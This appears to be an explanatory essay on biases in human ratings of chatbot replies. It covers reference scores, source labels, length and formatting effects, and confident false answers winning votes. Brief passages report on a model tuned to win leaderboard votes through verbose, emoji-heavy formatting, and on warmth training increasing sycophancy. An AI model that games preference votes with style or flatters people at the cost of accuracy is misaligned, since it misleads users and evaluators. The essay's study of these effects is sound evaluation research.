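Santhanam and Shaikh suspected in their 2019 study of answer formats that a human reply with a fixed score pulls ratings towards that score. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh tested this directly in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020).

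In one study, 77 crowd workers judged three chatbots' replies to 50 Reddit conversations. They scored each reply for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw the human reply, marked as the standard response with a score of 100 on both criteria. The others saw neither the human reply nor its score. Within each half, some workers scored both criteria on one screen and others on separate screens, which made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

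In each cell of the table, the first number is for workers without the marked reference and the second is for workers with it.

| Questions | Average score | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | 58.9 → 72.9 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| On separate screens | 61.3 → 69.0 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

The marked reference raised the average score in both versions. With both questions on one screen, the average moved about a third of the way to 100. Readability rose more, from 65.0 to 83.1, than coherence, which rose from 52.9 to 62.7. Consistency improved in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other.

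The size of the effect depends on very few people. Santhanam and colleagues also divided the workers into those who were faster than average and those who were slower. Among the faster workers, the reference raised the average score by about 2 points, whether both questions were on one screen or on separate screens. Among the slower ones, it raised the average by 33 points on one screen and by 24 points on separate screens. But the comparison groups of slower workers without a reference contained only seven and four people. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, and these are the ones that reproduce its overall averages.) On a scale with no fixed limits, a few people who tend to choose small numbers can lower an average a great deal. The reference probably does raise scores, but 14 points is a poor estimate of how much.

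### Why consistent ratings can still be wrong

A marked reference can make scores more consistent by leading raters to judge how closely a reply resembles the reference instead of how good it is. Suppose the evaluator marks Ben's reply, which is about splitting the plant, as 100. Chatbot 2 suggests that the basil needs more light, so every rater might give it 40 because it differs from Ben's reply. If the reference had been a different good reply from Ana's sister, the same raters could have given Chatbot 2 a score of 90.

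Raters may have become more consistent because they started using numbers in a more similar way, which would be useful, or because they started comparing each reply with the same human text, which would bring back the one-to-many problem that human judging was supposed to avoid. The number 100 alone probably can't explain the improvement. If it pulled every score the same fraction of the way towards 100, it would shrink the differences between replies and the disagreements between raters in equal proportion, and the consistency measure, which compares the two, would stay about the same.

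Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the human reply from the effect of its score, because workers saw either both or neither. An evaluator could separate them by adding two groups, one that sees the reply without the score and one that sees the score without the reply. An evaluator could also change the reference score. If the same chatbot replies averaged 73 next to a reference of 100 and 40 next to a reference of 50, it would be a mistake to read the first result as "73% as good as a person".

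Even if the reference did not pull the raters' scores, that interpretation would be unreliable, because the evaluator gave the human reply 100 in advance and the raters never judged it. A rude or false human reply would get the same score as an excellent one, and a chatbot that wrote a better reply could outscore it only if raters were willing to go above what looks like full marks.

### A reference score that raters can change

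Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *RADE*, used a more flexible version of this design to collect scores for training an automatic evaluator. Their 40 annotators saw a conversation, a human reply already scored on a five-point scale, and a chatbot's reply. They had to score the chatbot's reply higher than the human reply if it was better, lower if it was worse, and the same if there was no significant difference. They could revise the human reply's score if it seemed wrong.

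Showing the human reply with a preset score that annotators can change turns each rating into a numerical side-by-side comparison and lets annotators correct the score of a poor reference. But an annotator who accepts a preset score of 3 has only two steps above it and two below for rating the chatbot's reply. If the preset score is 5, she can't rate a better chatbot reply higher without first lowering the human reply's score, which takes extra effort and some confidence. An annotator in a hurry may well leave the reference at 5 and give the chatbot a 5 too, recording a win as a tie.

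Between 42% and 51% of the scores in the three datasets were 3s. Most replies may have been middling, or the reference scores may have pulled ratings towards the centre. It is unclear which, because Shi and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the same replies without seeing a score. At least three people rated each reply, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate (0.53 to 0.55).

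To compare a chatbot with people, it is simpler to leave the human reply unmarked and have raters judge it like any other. The results can then show if the human reply was bad. A marked reference is more useful when many groups of raters have to share one scale, but the evaluator should check that different references produce the same ranking of the chatbots.

### The same text under two labels

The evaluator might also tell raters which reply a person wrote. Researchers measure how this affects raters' judgment by giving identical texts different labels.

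In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by people or by a language model. The advice was labelled as human for 245 of them and as AI for 255, independently of its true source. The human label raised the average rating for quality from 3.60 to 3.91 (about 0.26 standard deviations) and for emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41. But advice that actually came from the model was rated higher than human advice on how well the writer seemed to understand the other person's thinking, averaging 4.17 compared with 3.50.

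If the quality ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations means that a random rating given under the human label is higher than one given under the AI label about 57% of the time. Two equally good texts would therefore appear to split 57 to 43 because of the label, a larger gap than the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. This is only a rough guide to side-by-side tests, because each participant saw only one kind of label.

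The gap could be wider when both labels appear together. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed the set contained both AI-written and human-written profiles, a result known as the Replicant Effect. A labelled comparison between Ben and a chatbot is a mixed set by design. Labelling only the chatbot's reply would also affect how people judge Ben's. The same paper notes that when some items carry a warning, those without one become more credible.

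In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels also made people think that content was less accurate. That could help a rater who would otherwise trust Chatbot 1's claim about basil, but it would make her just as suspicious of a true claim from Chatbot 2. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews, cites an experiment in which readers preferred news articles declared to be human-written, although the computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source.

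Counterbalancing the order doesn't remove this effect, because the label moves with the reply. In the formula, the human label adds a constant to the logit of Ben's reply whether it's shown first or second. To cancel it, the evaluator would have to swap the labels for half the raters, which means deceiving them and telling them the truth afterwards. Hiding the source is easier. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

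A labelled test is the right one for claims about how people will receive replies they know come from a chatbot. If Ana distrusts chatbots and will know that her gardening advice comes from one, a blind test would overstate how much she will like the advice. An evaluator who runs both blind and labelled tests can report how much of the result comes from the words and how much from the label.

Other notes on the screen can act like labels. Koo and colleagues added a made-up statistic to some pairs, such as a claim that 85% of people believed one system was better. By their measure, people followed the supposed majority in 47% of cases, compared with about 25% for random choice. People also favoured a system named in an irrelevant remark, such as that it liked oranges and apples, in 35% of cases, so part of the effect may come from drawing attention to a system. Raters should therefore not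 see how others have voted until they have finished.

### When raters guess the source

Raters still wonder who wrote what when the labels are removed. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems on a seven-point scale. Telling them that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised the ratings by 0.81 points, though some of that may be due to the poets' names and not to their being human. Another group was told nothing about the source and had to guess. People who thought a human had written a poem rated it 0.89 points higher than people who thought AI had written the same poem.

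The guesses were worse than chance, at 47.3% correct. People thought humans had written 61% of the AI-written poems but only 55% of the human-written ones, and they rated the AI-written poems higher (5.30 against 4.18). Hiding the source can therefore help a chatbot in two ways, because people like its text and because they think a person wrote it.

However, the guess may not have caused the 0.89-point difference. Someone who enjoys a poem may conclude for that reason that a human wrote it. The experiment with explicit labels doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose the label. Its effect was about the same size, which makes it plausible that guesses influence ratings too, but doesn't prove it.

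Raters also judge labels by their own ideas of how machines write. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how labels affect people's judgments of faulty arguments, polished or generic writing made some participants suspect that AI had written comments labelled as human. Typos or emotional language made others suspect that a person had written comments labelled as AI. To raters who rely on these signs, Ben's "lol" would make his reply look human under any label, and Chatbot 1's tidy sentences would make its reply look artificial.

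An evaluator can ask raters to guess the source, but only after they have voted, so that the question doesn't make them think about the source while voting. If the chatbot wins mainly when raters take it for a person, its lead may shrink once users know they are talking to a chatbot. The guesses can't show by how much, for the same reason as in the poetry experiment. To measure the change, the evaluator has to assign the labels herself and compare the votes.

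## How length, formatting and polish move the vote

The style of a reply can affect votes even if raters never wonder who wrote it. Ben's reply to Ana is 16 words long, starts without a capital letter and includes a "lol". A current chatbot might well answer her in 150 words, with a bulleted list and the important words in bold. Raters would see these differences before reading anything about basil. A style effect is the part of the vote that comes from such differences and would remain if the content were equal.

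### Why a human reply makes the problem worse

Two chatbots' replies usually look more like each other than like Ben's. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of answers written by language models. The answers averaged about 220 words, and the two in a pair differed by 91 words on average, about a fifth of their combined length. Ben's 16-word reply and a chatbot's 150-word reply differ by about four-fifths of their combined length.

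Style can also undo the blinding. If one reply in every pair is long and tidy and the other is short and careless, raters will soon work out which is the machine, even with the names hidden. Their votes may then include their feelings about AI, as if the replies had labels. This doesn't always hurt the chatbot. In the advice study by Kumar and colleagues, the models won even though raters suspected them more often. A measured style effect may therefore combine votes for the polish itself with votes for or against a suspected machine.

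### How strongly style goes with votes

In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. (If this figure covers all five criteria, it must leave out ties, since about half of those judgments were ties.) The annotators were trained, checked facts when needed and spent 12 minutes on each pair, so they probably didn't favor longer answers out of haste. But Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content varied together, so some of the longer answers may have won because they were better.

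AI judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, more often than people did. When judging overall quality, they chose the longer answer as often as people did if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 percentage points more often if one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Automatic judges are therefore poorly suited to comparing a short human reply with a long chatbot reply.

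Replies that are much longer than the alternative tend to win the vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes asks its users to choose between two replies. A reply that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Assuming that it makes no difference which side of the screen a reply appears on, the longer reply won about 77% of these comparisons, excluding ties.

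By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. These results are compatible, because most of the pairs in that dataset were nearly equal in length, so raters had little difference to react to. A small length effect between two similar chatbots therefore doesn't rule out a large one in a test against Ben.

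People may not know how much length matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI replies with what they rewarded. Replies that were one standard deviation longer got ratings 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the prompt, the model and the position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher. Length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features, although the survey hadn't asked about it. When people later rated two replies by the same model, the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation of length.

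Some voters probably use length as a shortcut. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both replies carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. Wu and Aji found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Ben's reply is short and has no capital letters.

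### Adding style to the formula

The formula for display order in the previous section can have a term for style instead:

logit P(A wins) = (a − b) + c × x

As before, a and b are the strengths of the replies. The new parts are x, the difference in style between them, and c, how strongly votes respond to that difference. For length, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses a proportional difference:

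x = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This is 0 when the replies are equally long and close to 1 when A is much longer. A 20-word difference counts for far more between replies of 20 and 40 words (0.33) than between replies of 500 and 520 (0.02).

Suppose a chatbot's replies are 48 words long and the human replies are 16, so x = 32/64 = 0.5, and c is 0.8. The chatbot wins 58% of the votes, a lead of 0.32 in logits. Length accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is more than the whole lead, so the strength difference is 0.32 − 0.4 = −0.08. By this formula, the chatbot would win 48% of the votes if the replies were equally long.

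Whether the chatbot is better than the person at equal lengths depends on c, the effect of length, and the votes in this test may not be enough to estimate it. If every chatbot reply is three times as long as the human one, x is always 0.5, and the evaluator knows only that (a − b) + 0.5c = 0.32. The chatbot is slightly worse than the person if c is 0.8, but if c is 0.2 it is better and would win 56% of votes at equal lengths. To estimate c, the evaluator needs pairs in which x varies, preferably including some where the human reply is longer.

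### Style control on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard has plenty of this variation because it compares many models that differ in wordiness. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added reply length and counts of Markdown lists, headers and bold text to the regression that turns votes into scores. The site, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone in April 2025 (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The table gives the coefficients.

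| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Length, Markdown, emoji and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

LMSYS normalised the features so that their coefficients could be compared. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a typical difference in length turns an even contest into 56 to 44, while a typical difference in lists gives only 51 to 49. Formatting looks more important when length is left out of the regression, because longer replies tend to have more lists and headings, whose coefficients then also reflect the effect of length.

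The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. The changes in rank make the changes in score look larger than they were, because at least five models had shared sixth place and many models can be within a few points of each other.

French voters seem to respond to different features than Chatbot Arena voters do. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from the French government's site, adding measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning, whereas bold had the smallest coefficient in the Chatbot Arena analysis. The voters may differ, but the two regressions also included different features, and when features overlap, each one's coefficient depends on which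 others are included.

The site is now called Arena and still uses style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in late October 2026. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to ranking search chatbots without style control in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections to the votes it collects during ordinary chats, one for a lean towards the reply on the left and one for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

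The search example is a reason not to take c from a leaderboard. If c changes between chat and search, it may also change between comparisons of two chatbots and comparisons of a chatbot with Ben.

### A chatbot tuned for votes

Developers can also use style effects to their advantage. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version took second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not the one Meta had released to the public.

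LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. The public version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

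The drop from 2nd to 32nd may partly reflect differences between the two versions other than style. But the experimental version also fell in the ranking when LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone, so style probably explains part of its success. Emoji may have had little effect, since their coefficient was close to zero (−0.004).

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a model's score listed before release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. This prevents a repeat of the Maverick confusion, but a developer can still tune the public model for votes. Such tuning may even happen by accident. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of how format preferences enter AI training, found that training data can cause significant bias even when less than 1% of it is biased.

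### Longer and better, or just longer?

Suppose Ben had added, "and only water it when the soil feels dry". His reply would be longer but also better, and would deserve extra votes. The regression counts these words the same as padding, so c reflects the average value of all extra words, whether or not they are useful. An adjusted score therefore shows how well a system does compared with what replies of that length usually get. If a chatbot's replies are long because they contain more good advice, the adjustment removes some of the credit for that advice.

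LMSYS acknowledges that style is hard to separate from quality. On a reasoning question, for example, an answer that shows its steps is longer and may also be more likely to be right. *What Wins a Vote?* likewise notes that the Chatbot Arena analysis couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, though presumably not because they enjoyed waiting. It suggests that users may take a slow reply for a more thorough one, but grants that something unmeasured could explain the link. Something unmeasured could also explain the link between length and votes, so such coefficients have to be interpreted with care.

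The evidence is mixed on whether raters prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but higher preference scores went with worse results on safety-critical criteria, so the extra length clearly did not bring greater safety. In the forum study *Too Good to Be Real?*, AI answers with needless explanation removed won slightly more often than direct ones. The two sets used different pairs, but the result makes it unlikely that raters simply reward length.

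Smith and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they compared Blender with and without a minimum reply length. The version with the minimum won clearly, which shows that making a chatbot write more can win votes, but its longer replies may also have been more interesting.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by editing replies. She could add ten words of padding to one copy of Ben's reply and ten words of sound advice to another, then compare each with the original. Any votes the padding gains are due to style, and any further votes the advice gains are due to content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

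### Four remedies

The table shows what four remedies would do to Ben's reply and to an invented chatbot reply that gives similar advice.

| Remedy | Ben's reply | Chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | "same here lol. think they cram like 20 plants into one pot, try splitting it up" | "**Don't worry, this is very common!** Two things usually help: • **Space:** split the plant into several pots. • **Light:** keep it on a sunny windowsill." |
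| Match lengths when generating | Unchanged | "Split the plant into several pots and keep it on a sunny windowsill. That usually helps!" |
| Strip formatting | Unchanged | "Don't worry, this is very common! Two things usually help: Space: split the plant into several pots. Light: keep it on a sunny windowsill." |
| Rewrite both in one register | "Same here. I think they cram about 20 plants into one pot, so try splitting it up." | "This is very common. Try splitting the plant into several pots and keeping it on a sunny windowsill." |
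| Adjust the votes afterwards | Unchanged | Unchanged |

**Matching lengths** changes how the chatbot writes. Zhao and Hawkins did something similar when they told their models to keep replies short. The test then measures how well the chatbot writes to a limit, which is useful if the finished product will have the same limit. If its users normally get 150-word replies, a result from 16-word replies is weak evidence of what they will think. An evaluator could instead keep only the pairs whose lengths already match, but in most of these the person would have had a lot to say.

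**Stripping formatting** is sensible if the replies would appear in a messaging app that can't display it. Otherwise it can be unfair to the chatbot, because labels it wrote for a list, such as "Space:" and "Light:", end up in the middle of a paragraph. Scale AI saw something similar with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often returned text without Markdown and tended to rank low. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Stripping also doesn't correct for length, which affected votes on Chatbot Arena more than formatting did.

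**Rewriting both replies in the same style** makes the test a comparison of ideas. It removes most of the clues to which reply is the machine's, but it also removes Ben's voice, which may be what Ana likes about hearing from him. Rewriting can also change the content. If an editor dropped "I think" from Ben's reply, it would sound more certain than he was, and a language model asked to tidy the text might correct a mistake or add a tip without flagging it. Someone who doesn't know who wrote which reply should therefore check that each rewrite keeps every claim from the original and adds none. If one reply is still longer because it contains more advice, that difference should stay.

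**Adjusting afterwards** leaves the replies as users would see them, so the evaluator can publish both the raw and the adjusted results. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for an automatic judge by predicting which answer it would prefer if both were the same length. The correction raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports correcting AI judges, which favour length more than people do. It doesn't show that human votes need the same correction, because Chatbot Arena's ranking came from human votes that were not yet adjusted for style. In a test against short human replies, the equal-length prediction may also extrapolate far beyond the length differences the raters saw.

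The raw vote on the original texts is the right measure of which reply Ana would rather receive, since she will see the length and formatting too. To compare the quality of the advice, the evaluator should rewrite a sample of the pairs in the same style and have new raters judge them. If the chatbot wins 58% of the votes on the original texts and 50% on the rewritten ones, its lead probably came from presentation, as long as the rewriting didn't change the advice.

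## Why a fluent or friendly reply can win while being wrong

Chatbot 1 comforts Ana by telling her, falsely, that basil only lives for about two weeks. A rater who knows nothing about basil wouldn't notice the error, so the reply can win votes for its warmth without losing any for being wrong. Rewriting the reply in Ben's style would remove some of the charm, but the same rater would still miss the error.

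### What has to happen before an error costs votes

A rater notices a reply's warmth and polish just by reading it, but an error changes her vote only if she recognizes it and counts it against the reply.

1. She has to register the claim. Chatbot 1 mentions the two weeks on the way to telling Ana that nothing was her fault, so a rater may read straight past it.
2. She has to doubt it, which is likely if she grows herbs and unlikely if she doesn't.
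3. If she isn't sure, she has to look it up, and a worker who earns a few cents per item loses money by doing so.
4. She has to think that the error matters for the question. "Which reply is friendlier?" gives her no reason to count it, and "Which reply is better?" leaves the decision to her.

Raters put fluency ahead of qualities such as factuality when evaluators ask for a single preference without clear guidance, according to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares today's language models with the machine translation systems of the 2000s and finds this weakness in how people judge both. Translation researchers had a similar worry about systems that produced smooth sentences that didn't match the original.

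### How many raters have to notice

The formula for order and style can show how much it matters whether a rater notices the false claim. Suppose Chatbot 1's warmth and polish add 0.5 to its log-odds of winning, noticing the false claim subtracts 2.0, and the two replies are otherwise equally good.

- If a rater doesn't notice the error, the logit for Chatbot 1 is 0.5, so it wins 62% of the time.
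- If she does, the logit is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, so it wins 18% of the time.

If one rater in five notices, Chatbot 1 wins 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 53% of the votes. It wins half the votes when the share of raters who notice is (62.2 − 50) / (62.2 − 18.2), or about 28%. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| Style advantage | Penalty if noticed | Wins when unnoticed | Wins when noticed | Wins if one in five notices | Share who must notice for a level vote |
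|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 55% | 14% | 47% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 62% | 18% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 62% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 27% | 64% | 50% |

With an unlimited penalty, everyone who notices the error votes for Ben. But if the style advantage is 0.5 and one rater in five notices, the false reply still gets half the votes. So telling raters to be strict about errors achieves little unless they also notice more of them. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 53%.

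Errors have an even smaller effect on the result of a whole test. Suppose that the human replies are all true, and that the chatbot's replies win 62% of the time when they are true and 53% when they contain false statements. A chatbot with false statements in 10% of its replies would win 61.1% of the votes, and one with false statements in 30% would win 59.3%. An evaluator would need about 12,000 votes on each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so an ordinary preference test could show no clear change even if a chatbot's error rate tripled.

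In this example, style doesn't affect how many raters notice the error. If a confident tone also makes raters less suspicious, fewer of them will notice it, which gives the false reply a second advantage.

### Errors in confident text

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports signs of both effects. The study used three writing tasks instead of chat: summarising news articles, describing products, and answering "how to" questions.

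The first experiment by Hosking and colleagues covered 900 outputs, some by language models and some by people. One group of crowd workers checked each output for ten types of error, including repetition, irrelevance and false statements. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did failures of faithfulness, where the output misrepresented the text it was given.

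Factual errors carried little weight in the quality ratings, perhaps because raters missed them or perhaps because they noticed them and didn't mind much. Workers who had just checked an output for errors gave quality scores that followed those errors more closely, which is some evidence that the other raters missed them. But one person's error marks and quality score would tend to match anyway, since both reflect the same impression of the text.

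The second experiment used 1,500 outputs to test the effect of tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, or to use simple or complex language. They also checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction about confidence | Crowd workers | Researchers |
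|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. The workers were supposed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so either many didn't or they didn't think the confident claims needed checking. The researchers' sample had only about 60 outputs per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. The gap between the researchers' results and the crowd's is much too large for the small sample to explain.

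People's general impression of a reply can also affect how factual they think it is. As an attention check, the workers sometimes saw an output that belonged to a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though a mismatched output can still be true. A reply that makes a good impression may similarly be rated as more factual than it is.

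Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that sounding assertive raises the score. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Outputs with the authoritative instruction got slightly higher quality scores, and those with the cautious instruction got the lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters have good reason to mark down a refusal.

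Crowd workers reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the four models in the first experiment. These differences amount to a handful of outputs, and the workers missed many errors, so the human texts may not really have been less accurate. Still, an evaluator who checks only the chatbot's reply for errors is assuming that the human reply is correct, and it may not be.

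Hosking and colleagues also cite a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers. Raters preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. These figures don't show how often a wrong answer won, since raters might have picked ChatGPT mostly when it was right.

### Long false answers against short true ones

Wu and Aji avoided that problem by putting in the errors themselves. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each. The versions differed in length, language mistakes, and the number and seriousness of factual errors. The researchers corrected any version that didn't have the intended flaws. The table shows the Elo ratings of four versions, based on votes by 377 crowd workers and by the small group of experts.

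| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The long answer with major errors would get about 58% of the votes against the short correct one under the crowd's Elo ratings, but 31% under the experts' ratings, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer.

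One answer about stress made major errors, recommending ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Based on the crowd's ratings, answers with major errors would still get about 41% of the votes against a correct answer of the same length.

Careless voting probably explains part of this. Random clicks pull every rating towards the starting value of 1000, and the crowd's ratings were all fairly close to it. But random clicks can't put a false answer above a true one, so the crowd must have liked something about the longer answers, presumably the extra detail, more than it disliked their errors.

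Wu and Aji also asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955, so either kind was about equally likely to win. The worked example would lead us to expect this, because asking about accuracy makes an error count for more once a rater has found it but doesn't help her find it. The experts, who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries and spent about two minutes on each comparison, did better on accuracy. They weren't specialists in the topics, so careful reading may matter more than specialist knowledge for errors as plain as Floga.

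### Sounding knowledgeable

Asking who knows more has a similar weakness, because a rater who doesn't look anything up can judge only who sounds knowledgeable. Li and colleagues used ACUTE-EVAL to ask this about conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia task, in which people could look things up while they chatted. When raters compared these people with a chatbot that couldn't look things up, they chose the person as more knowledgeable only 48% of the time.

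That is effectively a tie. A version of the same chatbot with access to Wikipedia did about as well against people (53%), and raters had no real preference between the two versions, choosing the one with access 49% of the time. Either Wikipedia added little to this chatbot's replies, or raters couldn't see what it added.

The chatbot was a retrieval chatbot, which picks its replies from a store of sentences that people have written. Many of those people probably had Wikipedia open as they wrote, so the chatbot could say well-informed things without being able to look anything up, but it couldn't supply a fact that its store lacked. The results were quite different for the two chatbots that composed their own sentences. Raters chose the one with Wikipedia over the one without it 79% of the time, and they chose people over the one without it 76% of the time.

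The result shows that a speaker can seem as knowledgeable as a person with an encyclopedia by repeating fluent sentences that other people wrote. It doesn't show that false replies beat true ones, because nobody checked whether the statements in these conversations were true. Finding out which speaker is right would require a different test.

### How often raters choose the false answer now

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which makes the remaining ones harder to study. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to use questions that two chatbots had both answered badly, according to users of a public comparison site. By the time of the experiment, current models could answer most of those questions correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. The errors that remain as models improve may be the ones raters are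 least likely to notice.

Two recent studies give an idea of how often people choose the less accurate of two answers. Neither compares a chatbot with a person.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers, inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one answer of each pair, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. On average, annotators picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time and the one with the inserted errors 23% of the time.

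Choosing the accurate answer doesn't prove that an annotator found the errors, because a guess would also be right half the time. If everyone who noticed an error voted against it and everyone else guessed, then 54% noticed and 46% guessed, and half of the guessers make up the 23% who chose the answer with errors. The true share who noticed may well be lower, because the calculation leaves out ties, which people who saw no difference would often declare. Unlike Chatbot 1's errors, these also weren't in an answer with a style advantage.

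*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller comparison. Annotators saw two conversations about the same question, along with background material for judging the final answers. They called a tie in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times and the one with the lower score 16 times (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 41%). A language model assigned the correctness scores, so some of those 16 cases may reflect the model's mistakes rather than the annotators'.

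People chose the less accurate answer in about a quarter of the cases where they picked one. That share would presumably be higher if the less accurate answers were consistently warmer or more polished, but these studies didn't deliberately vary style.

Yazan and colleagues varied the warmth of a chatbot's replies, though they measured belief instead of votes. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Some participants got the suggestions in a neutral style, while others got the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a friendly offer to discuss the topic further.

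When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. They could search the web with a button on the page, and they earned a small reward for accuracy. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, since some checked every answer and others never did, based on how much they already trusted chatbots. In the worked example, the share of raters who notice the error would therefore depend heavily on who is rating.

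This experiment comes closer to isolating tone than the votes on Ben and Chatbot 1 could, because the warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones. It also suggests that the problem extends to conversation, which Hosking and colleagues couldn't show with writing tasks. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article.

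### Does a warm chatbot make more mistakes?

Warmth may affect how many errors a chatbot makes, as well as how people respond to them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, making them warmer but keeping the same content, and trained five models on the result. They compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Nature published the study in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

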